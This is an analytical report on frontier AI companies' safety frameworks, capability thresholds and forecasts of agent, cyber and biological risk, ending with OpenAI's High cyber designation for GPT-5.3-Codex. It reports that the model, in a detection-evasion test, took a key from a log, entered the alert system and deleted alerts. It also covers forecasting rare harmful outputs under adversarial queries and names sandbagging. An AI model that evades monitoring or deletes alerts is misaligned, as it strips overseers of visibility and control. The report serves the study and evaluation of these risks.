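In 2025, three areas met OpenAI's criteria for tracking: cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be developing each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

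The requirement that a risk be measurable excludes some of the dangers that are hardest to forecast. OpenAI put several of these on a separate research list, including sandbagging and the ability to act for long periods without direction. It dropped persuasion from the framework altogether, saying that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for wider solutions does not excuse OpenAI from doing its part.

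To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests. It sets a score in advance, called a canary threshold. If a model reaches that score, the company can no longer rule out that it has the dangerous capability, though the score doesn't prove that it does. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then reviews the results and can ask for more evidence, such as trials by human experts. The group makes a recommendation based on all the evidence, and the chief executive or an appointee decides. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

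OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. By December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could be High for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Two months later, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High.

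### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024, with thresholds called critical capability levels. The company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. The framework has one level for cyber, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected harm.

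The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* adds tracked capability levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. These cover weapons of mass destruction and AI research and misalignment, but not cyber, where the company still has no formal step below the critical level. The revision also raises the standard of protection against theft for models that people could misuse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, explains that the new standard adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

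Google and OpenAI treat internal use differently. If a Google model reaches the cyber level, the company must protect it from theft, but the framework requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, so Google can keep developing the model and using it internally without them. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cyber capability.

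Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Twelve companies had such policies by the time METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic organised its policy around AI Safety Levels, packages of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* notes that Anthropic uses these levels to take a broader view of a model, whereas the other two companies rate each dangerous capability separately.

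In cyber, Anthropic looked for the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were new chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware, and large network intrusions that are hard to detect. But version 2.2 of the policy, from 2025, listed this among capabilities that needed further investigation and did not tie it to a particular safety level, so Anthropic had not decided in advance how it would respond.

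### Why a safety margin is a forecast

Companies can't test a model continuously, so a model might cross a threshold between two tests. To prevent this, a company can set a lower warning level and respond when a model reaches it. The gap between the warning level and the threshold depends on how much a model could improve before the next test.

OpenAI's 2023 framework called for testing whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind defines effective compute as a single number that combines model size, the amount of data, computing power and better algorithms. Anthropic's 2025 policy used a fourfold increase. Google's 2024 framework used a sixfold increase, which the company estimated was roughly the same as making a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, Google planned to set its warning signs at least that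 far ahead of the critical level.

Suppose that an ability becomes dangerous at a score of T, that models gain at most g points per doubling of effective compute, and that the company tests each time effective compute has grown k-fold. The alarm then has to be no higher than

A = T − g × log₂(k)

If the danger threshold T is 80 and a model gains g = 10 points per doubling, a company that tests at every doubling can set its alarm at 70. If it tests only at every sixfold increase, the model can gain about 26 points between tests, so the company has to set its alarm at 54.

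The formula depends on an accurate forecast of g. If models actually gain 15 points per doubling, one that scores 53 sets off no alarm and reaches about 92 by the next test. The company then discovers the danger only some time after it arose. If training continues while staff build the safeguards, the margin must cover that period too.

A single value of g works badly for abilities that appear suddenly, such as completing a 50-step attack. An alarm based on completed attacks would have to go off at almost the first success, but one based on individual steps could leave a wider margin.

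Fine-tuning (further training on particular tasks) and better tools also improve models, but may barely change the compute figure. Google therefore added a second rule in 2024, to test models after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A time-based rule helps only if the forecast of progress over those three months is right.

Both companies later moved away from fixed intervals. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires tests before deployment, and earlier tests during development if its forecasts suggest that a model could already pose a severe risk. Google's 2026 framework requires a full assessment for a model's first external release and for later versions that are materially more capable. Google may test more often, or move its alarms, if fast progress makes the margin inadequate. These schedules are more flexible, but they depend on someone noticing that progress has sped up.

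Wide margins lead to false alarms. When a Google model sets off an alarm but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level, it can move the alarm closer to that level. This is reasonable when the alarm was too cautious, but it would be dangerous if the company did it repeatedly to avoid delays.

### A threshold that moves with the defences

Danger thresholds for cyber capabilities can change over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that people keep finding new flaws and patching old ones, so an ability that is advanced today may be routine defensive practice later. Forum members' thresholds mostly concern whether a model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out whole attacks by itself. Nearly every company also mentions zero-days.

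Several definitions depend on how good the defences are. OpenAI refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and Meta to corporate networks that follow best practice. According to the Forum, there is little agreement on what best practice is. If companies used AI to fix most of the flaws in their networks, the same model might be able to break into a reasonably hardened network one year and fail the next. Meta makes this dependence explicit in one threshold, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit critical zero-days before defenders find and patch them. Faster patching would make that threshold harder to reach.

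Other definitions depend on what attackers already have. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond publicly available research and tools, so the baseline rises each time someone releases a stronger tool. A series of models could each add a little without crossing the threshold, yet together make attackers far more capable. OpenAI avoids this for biological weapons by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, but its cyber definitions have no fixed date.

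Words like "significant" and "material" leave further room for judgement. Most of the thresholds also focus on unskilled attackers and barely cover expert, well-funded groups, which may gain less from a model but could do more harm with it. The Forum suggests using training compute to identify models that need attention, then comparing them with a reference model to see whether general capability relevant to cyber has changed materially. This method suits capabilities that arise as byproducts, because a general improvement would trigger a cyber test even if nobody had trained the model for cyber work.

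### Companies that grade themselves

The main objection to all these frameworks is that the companies write the thresholds, judge whether their own models have crossed them, and can change them when they become inconvenient. At OpenAI, the leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. Deciding that a model has crossed a threshold can delay a product, and the person who decides also runs the business.

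The rules on safeguards also leave room for judgment. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the company doesn't say how sure it has to be. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

Revisions have tightened some parts of these policies and loosened others. In 2025 OpenAI made its cyber thresholds easier to reach and gave more attention to risks from models used inside the company. But it also weakened its promise of outside checks. In 2023 it said independent third parties would audit its evaluations. Under the 2025 version, it works with outside evaluators if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and if outside evaluation is available and feasible.

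OpenAI and Google can also consider what their competitors do. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first establish that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google may consider which similar models are already public when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The reasoning is that one company's safeguards achieve little if attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one has a lot of influence over the others' safeguards.

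The companies' reply is partly practical. Shevlane and colleagues argued that nothing can replace a developer's own tests, because its staff know how the model works and have deeper access to it than outsiders do. OpenAI described its first thresholds as speculative and said it would refine them as research progressed. A company that could never revise its rules would have had to keep a Critical threshold that covered all software and that perhaps no model would ever have met.

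These are good reasons for companies to run tests and update their definitions, but weaker reasons to let companies alone make the final decision. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted outside researchers and auditors to examine models, and suggested that a risky training run might eventually need approval from an auditor or regulator. Laws in California and the EU have since added some legal duties, which OpenAI (2026) addresses in a separate governance framework.

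Publishing the thresholds does let outsiders compare the 2023 and 2025 definitions and check whether a model's published results meet them. Companies have also applied the rules to themselves. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated its own model as Critical and reported that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. This is evidence that a self-imposed threshold can affect a company's decisions, but it is poor evidence of how often companies miss or explain away a crossing, because outsiders would seldom hear about those cases.

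## Forecasts of agents, rare failures and biological risk, 2024 to 2025

Companies that promise safeguards at a capability threshold need to estimate when a model will reach it. In 2025 researchers published forecasts of how well AI agents would score on coding and hacking tests, how often a released model would do things its testers never saw, and how much AI would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Many of these forecasts can now be checked.

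### Predicting scores from the release date

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting the best score that any model will have on a test by a given date. Two predict the score directly from either training compute or the model's release date. The other four first use one of those inputs to estimate the model's general ability, then predict the score from that estimate.

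They tried two measures of general ability. One was the first principal component of scores on many benchmarks, which Ruan and colleagues had used in their observational scaling laws. The other was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a platform where people choose the better of two models' answers. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

When the input is the release date, the calculation follows the two steps of Ruan and colleagues' method, except that general ability rises linearly with the date instead of with the logarithm of compute. The team fitted this line only to models that set a record when they came out, because new risks are most likely to appear in the best models. In the second step, they fitted the S-shaped curve that converts ability into a score to every model with a known score, because the few record-setting models would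 provide very little data for any one test.

Pimpale and colleagues backtested the six methods by using older data to predict results they already knew. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points across six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

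| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The team chose the release date and Elo rating, the second most accurate combination, because nearly every leading public model has an Elo rating. Many lack some of the benchmark scores that the first component requires, and most companies no longer disclose training compute. Release date is a useful input only because compute and algorithms have both improved steadily, so the forecast assumes that they will continue to do so.

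The backtest only modestly supports a forecast of agents' scores almost a year ahead, because some of the test periods lasted just two months and none of the six benchmarks involved an agent.

### Too high on coding, too low on hacking

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores for January 2026 on three benchmarks for agents. SWE-Bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems for a model to fix. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional-level competitions. RE-Bench tests AI research skills on open-ended machine learning problems, where a score of 1 matches the level human experts reached.

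An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with the team's simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The team therefore made a low forecast, for models with little elicitation, and a high one that also drew on the best published results. The two forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified were 54% and 87%, although the paper's introduction gives 55% and 85%.

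The publication AI Digest also collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, who were mostly early in their AI careers and expected fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes. The table shows both groups of forecasts beside the best scores.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, low | Pimpale and colleagues, high | AI Digest median | Best score by end of 2025 |
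|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The coding score comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. The card puts OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 76%, so the high forecast was about 6 points too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a larger overestimate in the scenario *AI 2027*, which predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best model had reached 74.5%. The low forecast of 54% is hard to check because developers publish scores from their own scaffolds.

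On Cybench, the high forecast was 16 points below the 82% that Claude Opus 4.5 scored on the 39 tasks Anthropic ran. It would have looked about right one model earlier, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60%.

Pimpale and colleagues had given two reasons why their forecasts might be too low. Few people had yet tried hard to elicit good results on Cybench, so even the high forecast was based on weak attempts. Nearly all their data also came from models that had improved mainly through larger training runs, while a new kind of model, starting with OpenAI's o1, was spending much more compute on reasoning before answering.

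Better reasoning should have raised coding scores too, but SWE-Bench Verified left less room for improvement. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed, and in its own tests 13% had never been solved by any model. The S-shaped curve was based on the assumption that a model could eventually reach 100%. Epoch AI doubts that flawed problems explain the whole shortfall and suggests that some of it may be due to chance.

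Some of AI Digest's respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they thought the test was hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to withhold high hacking scores, because these would bring more scrutiny.

Anthropic called the improvement in Opus 4.5's cyber ability "within expectation for general improvements to coding capability" and long-horizon reasoning. If so, the improvement was a byproduct of general progress, and a method that forecasts from general ability should predict it. An Elo rating may be too crude a measure of general ability for such forecasts, since it mostly reflects which answers people like in conversation.

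Pimpale and colleagues forecast that models would match the human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed that level by the end of 2025, at least on the five of seven tasks that evaluators ran. That was about a year before the forecast date but within the interval. An interval almost eight years wide does little to help a company decide when to build safeguards.

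### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Developers can't tell from a benchmark score how often a released model will give dangerous help. They train models to refuse such requests, and evaluators check the refusals with hundreds or thousands of queries, but users then send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for a way to predict failures that a test of ordinary size would miss.

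Their method uses the fact that a model may answer the same query differently each time. If the model refuses a query 9,999 times out of 10,000 and complies once, the query's elicitation probability is 0.01%. A single answer would almost certainly be a refusal, but the probability measures how often the query would work.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Q(100) is then the level of the top 1% of queries, and also a fair guess at the worst query in a set of 100. Jones and colleagues found that for large n

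−log Q(n) = K × n^(−c)

where K and c are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

In an invented example, an evaluator writes 1,000 queries that try to get instructions for making a poison. The highest elicitation probability, 1 in 10,000, is an estimate of Q(1,000), and the tenth highest, 1 in a million, is an estimate of Q(100). In base-10 logarithms, −log Q falls from 6 to 4 as n grows from 100 to 1,000, so each further tenfold increase in n should multiply −log Q by two thirds again.

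| Number of queries | −log Q | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |

If the evaluator sends each of the 1,000 queries once, the model will almost certainly refuse them all. But among 100,000 queries, the most effective one should work about one time in 60, and a user who sent it 100 times would have about an 81% chance of getting the instructions. If users send each of the 100,000 queries once, the chance that at least one works is roughly 10%. Most of that chance comes from the many queries that are slightly less effective than the most effective one.

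Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on instructions for 10 chemical and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all settings, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the misses must have been large. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten did worse and usually underestimated the danger.

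These figures mostly concern the probability that a model produces one particular sentence, which researchers can calculate without generating any answers. But a real attacker would accept any wording that works. In a smaller experiment with generated answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The assumption most likely to fail is that users' queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same source, but real attackers learn what a model refuses and change their approach. If one of them finds a phrasing that works half the time, and the evaluator's 1,000 queries included nothing like it, the forecast of 1.7% will be far too low. A developer can reduce this problem by testing on queries from earlier users, though this won't help with new tricks.

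The forecast also depends on very few queries. If the best query in the example had worked 1 time in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, −log Q would halve at each step, and the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 18% instead of 1.7%. Fitting the line to ten points instead of the two used here makes the forecast steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the test set. They also checked the method only up to about 100,000 queries, far fewer than a popular model receives.

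For dual-use capabilities, the method mainly forecasts how well safeguards will hold. It could estimate how often a model that normally refuses to write exploits will write one anyway, but it does not predict whether the next model will write better ones.

### Asking experts about biological risk

Researchers have asked people to judge how much harm will follow, since scores and failure rates don't measure it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, then revised their estimates for 13 hypothetical scenarios in which AI had reached a particular ability.

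The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of fixing problems in laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The risk fell back to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against users who try to get around refusals, and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

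Most respondents thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. AI could not yet do so when they answered, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey and before the forecasts were published. The Institute found this out only because its researchers worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to measure how well human teams do on the test. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that individual virologists, with access to the internet, averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test.

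The experts were imagining a world where AI reached this level by early 2026, years before most of them expected it. Some of the fivefold increase in their estimate probably reflected what such fast progress would imply about AI in general, so it does not show that the risk rose fivefold in April 2025. When the Institute surveyed a different panel later in 2025, after o3 had reached that level, the median estimate for a similar question was still 0.3%.

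AI Digest's respondents also expected slower progress in biology. They gave a median probability of 30% that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and it did. The outcome depended on the company's decision as much as on a model's capabilities.

### A laboratory trial

The Institute's later panel forecast the results of an experiment instead of a benchmark, and this time the experts overestimated AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off. They had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, without being told how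 to do the work or which materials to use. Together, these tasks resemble the steps for making a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 forecasters had expected. The table gives the median forecasts for the share of participants who would complete all three tasks. The 77 also included 30 biosecurity experts, whose answers fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

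| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI finished, and 5 of the 76 without it. That is far below the 27% that the median forecaster expected, even allowing for chance. The trial is weaker evidence about how much AI helped, because so few people finished. Its results are compatible with AI having raised the success rate by a factor of up to 2.6, a range that includes the factor of a little over two that the median forecasts implied.

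Other results in the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and more people completed each step with AI than without it, except for one step. In growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants found it hard to get accurate DNA sequences from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

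This again looks like the arithmetic of long tasks, as small gains at each step had almost no visible effect on the number of people who finished. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected only slow change. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial was 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. They also lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The superforecasters did better than the virologists here, but they had done worse in an earlier tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that models later achieved, while experts in the field had given 24.6%. One possible explanation is that superforecasters tend to expect less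 change, which makes their forecasts more accurate when a new technology disappoints and less accurate when it improves quickly.

Cyber forecasters have less evidence to work from. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a model's ability would help with a particular step of a cyberattack. Workshop participants also discussed using language models to simulate experts, because human experts are scarce and expensive and seldom know both AI and the relevant risk.

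### What each method needs before it can start

Like the older scaling laws, Pimpale and colleagues' method needs an existing benchmark with scores from enough models to fit a curve. They could forecast scores on Cybench because that benchmark already existed.

Jones and colleagues' method needs a model that the evaluator can query and a definition of the behaviour to look for. A developer who applies it just before release can still delay the release or strengthen the model's refusals, but will not have time to build safeguards that take months. Testing earlier versions during training would give more warning, if the finished model fails in similar ways.

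Experts can make forecasts years before there is a test or a model, because they need only a well-posed question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about novices synthesising influenza before anyone had run a large trial of novices in a laboratory. But a question can stop being well posed after people have answered it. AI Digest's respondents gave a median probability of 40% that OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating from medium to high in 2025. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework that April, so nobody could score the forecast.

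## The first High designation for cyber capability, June 2025 to February 2026

OpenAI designated a model as High for biology almost seven months before it did so for cyber. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published that June, it warned that upcoming models would reach the High level, at which a model could give novices with basic training meaningful help in creating biological or chemical threats. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, expected some successors of the o3 model to reach that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). The company wanted to decide how strong its safeguards should be before any attack. It had already applied early versions to o3, which was still below the threshold, and learned from this how to improve its staff's review of suspicious activity.

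The warning gave no date, but it came true 29 days later, on 17 July, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology. The agent can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report that came with the model, acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on a virology test, and it scored below the median expert on questions about fixing laboratory protocols. It did better where it could search the literature, correctly answering four of ten very hard questions from SecureBio, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts found that it could compress days of research into minutes, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

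OpenAI made the designation because its previous models were already close to the threshold, and a series of small improvements can take a model across it even if no single one looks important. Comparing each model only with the one before can miss this cumulative change. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), recommended the precautionary classification as an example for other developers. OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way in August 2025.

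Anthropic had taken a similar step in May, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. These safeguards are for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some related but harmless tasks. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the announcement, Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but had not established that it had.

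### Cyber scores rise in late 2025

GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming tasks, scored 76%. OpenAI had switched in July to a harder set of challenges, on which models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower, so these scores can't be compared with earlier ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) attributes much of the gain to the model's ability to work for longer. Someone attacking a computer system tries many paths and runs commands that produce long logs, which soon fill a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. OpenAI had trained the new model in compaction, which lets it continue coherently from one window to the next, and allowed it up to ten windows in the tests. Compaction helps with any long programming task, so this part of the gain looks like a byproduct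 of general improvement.

Irregular, a company that tests the security of frontier models, found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. The new model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. Irregular had little time to experiment with compaction and did not make full use of it. A forecaster who saw only Irregular's test would have thought that cyber ability had barely changed in three months, rather than nearly tripled as OpenAI's test suggested.

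OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided the model did not have High cyber capability. The model had missed the thresholds on two of OpenAI's three cyber tests. The group still recommended harder tests, faster work on safeguards, and better elicitation when outsiders test the models. It also suggested looking for ways a model could cause severe harm beyond the two in the framework.

The system card predicted that models would cross the High threshold "in the near future". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) repeated the prediction in December for GPT-5.2-Codex, which also fell short of the threshold. The crossing came 79 days after the November prediction and 49 days after the December one. The prediction was a useful warning, but it is hard to score as a forecast because it had no date or probability, and OpenAI itself decided when it had come true.

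By then OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), which announced this, described the level differently from OpenAI's own framework. It included developing working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which is arguably harder than the framework's test of exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws. It also included meaningful help with stealthy intrusions, which is easier than the framework's test of automating a whole operation. Two people forecasting when a model would reach High could therefore have been predicting different things, depending on which description they used.

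OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the main reason for the warning was the models' ability to work for long periods. This makes brute-force attacks possible, in which a model keeps trying until something works. He added that a defended network would catch such attacks fairly easily. An attacker who wants to avoid detection needs a model that makes few mistakes, and this became important in OpenAI's decision.

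### Three skills and three tests

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyber capability. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how OpenAI reached the decision.

OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm through either of the framework's two routes to High, and found that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid discovery. OpenAI chose one test for each skill and set a canary threshold on each test.

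| Skill | Test | What counts as success | GPT-5.2-Codex, then GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding advanced exploits | Professional-level CTFs | At least one success in 12 attempts | No material change |
| Attacking from start to finish | Cyber range with 15 scenarios | At least one success in 16 attempts | 53%, then 80% |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, 34 tasks on web applications | Success on a single attempt, averaged over 3 runs | 87%, then 90% |

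In CVE-Bench, a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications. OpenAI gave the model only a general description of the task and no source code, so it had to probe each application from outside. OpenAI's security experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward. The test is meant to show how reliably a model finds them, since repeated failures cost money and can alert defenders.

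Each test leaves out something important. CTFs follow a path their designers laid out in advance, and don't require a model to plan a campaign, deceive people or adapt to defenders. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, where flaws have narrower effects than those in an operating system. The cyber range is more realistic, but it doesn't represent a well-defended target, and it has less of the clutter that makes the best route hard to find in a real network.

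For these reasons, OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a model to be High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could not rule out that it was High and decided to treat it as if it were.

The rule that a High model must pass all three is an assumption. Under the framework, a model that automates the discovery and exploitation of important flaws is High even if it can't run a whole operation. But such a model could fail the range, and the testing rule would then keep it from being designated High. OpenAI responds that past incidents required all three skills. But people carried out those attacks, and a criminal group could use a model for the exploits and do the rest itself.

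### How much depended on three percentage points

The formal designation seems to have changed between December and February because of CVE-Bench. CTF performance did not change, and CVE-Bench was the only test on which OpenAI had explicitly reported GPT-5.2-Codex as below the threshold. The text of the system cards doesn't give the threshold, but it must have been above 87% and no higher than 90% if neither it nor GPT-5.2-Codex's score changed.

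A model makes 102 attempts, three at each of 34 tasks, so the difference between 87% and 90% is about three attempts. If all attempts were independent and equally difficult, two models of identical ability would more than half the time differ by at least three successes. The real noise is probably smaller, because a model may always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others. Even so, a difference of three attempts is weak evidence that one model is more consistent than the other.

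A difference of three percentage points can still matter over a long campaign. A model with an 87% success rate gets through ten attempts without a mistake about 25% of the time, and one with a 90% rate does so about 35% of the time. But these figures are no evidence that dangerous attacks begin at 90%. A threshold has to be set somewhere, and models just above and below it will always be similar.

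The range provides stronger evidence of a real improvement. In one new scenario, a model must notice that a server is running an altered program, find a copy, reverse-engineer it and exploit a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the necessary memory addresses, but GPT-5.3-Codex did not need them. It was also the first model to complete a scenario in which the attacker's connections to the target keep failing.

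GPT-5.3-Codex also found weaknesses that OpenAI had not intended to include. In a scenario about avoiding detection, it at first set off so many alerts that it could not finish. It then found a key in a log, used it to get into the alert system, deleted the alerts and retrieved the flag. After OpenAI fixed the oversight, the model kept trying similar methods without success and failed the scenario in the final results.

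The rise from 53% to 80% exaggerates the difference from OpenAI's earlier models. On the 11 scenarios OpenAI used in December, GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten, GPT-5.2-Codex eight and the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nine. GPT-5.3-Codex solved two of the four added scenarios, and the earlier two models solved none. Chance also affects the results, because a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 56% of the time.

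Irregular's results showed no clear jump. The table gives average success rates from its February tests.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2-thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not treated as High, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category. These comparisons are imperfect because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex with different software. The choice of software and challenges can change scores a lot. For example, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 79% on network attacks in December and 68% in February. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints.

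Evidence from real software was more worrying. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, used GPT-5.3-Codex to find previously unknown bugs in open-source and commercial programs. The model was still producing new results after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens.

It is less clear than it had been in November whether the model's cyber ability was a byproduct of general improvement. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief Asia. General progress and deliberate training therefore both contributed, and the published scores don't separate their effects.

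### Treating a model as High without proof

The "cannot rule out" standard guards against judging a model weak when its abilities were only poorly elicited. If OpenAI had required proof that a model could cause severe harm, that proof might have come only from a real attack. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote, "If you don't know that it isn't High, then it is High," and praised the company for this decision, though he had criticised the framework in 2025.

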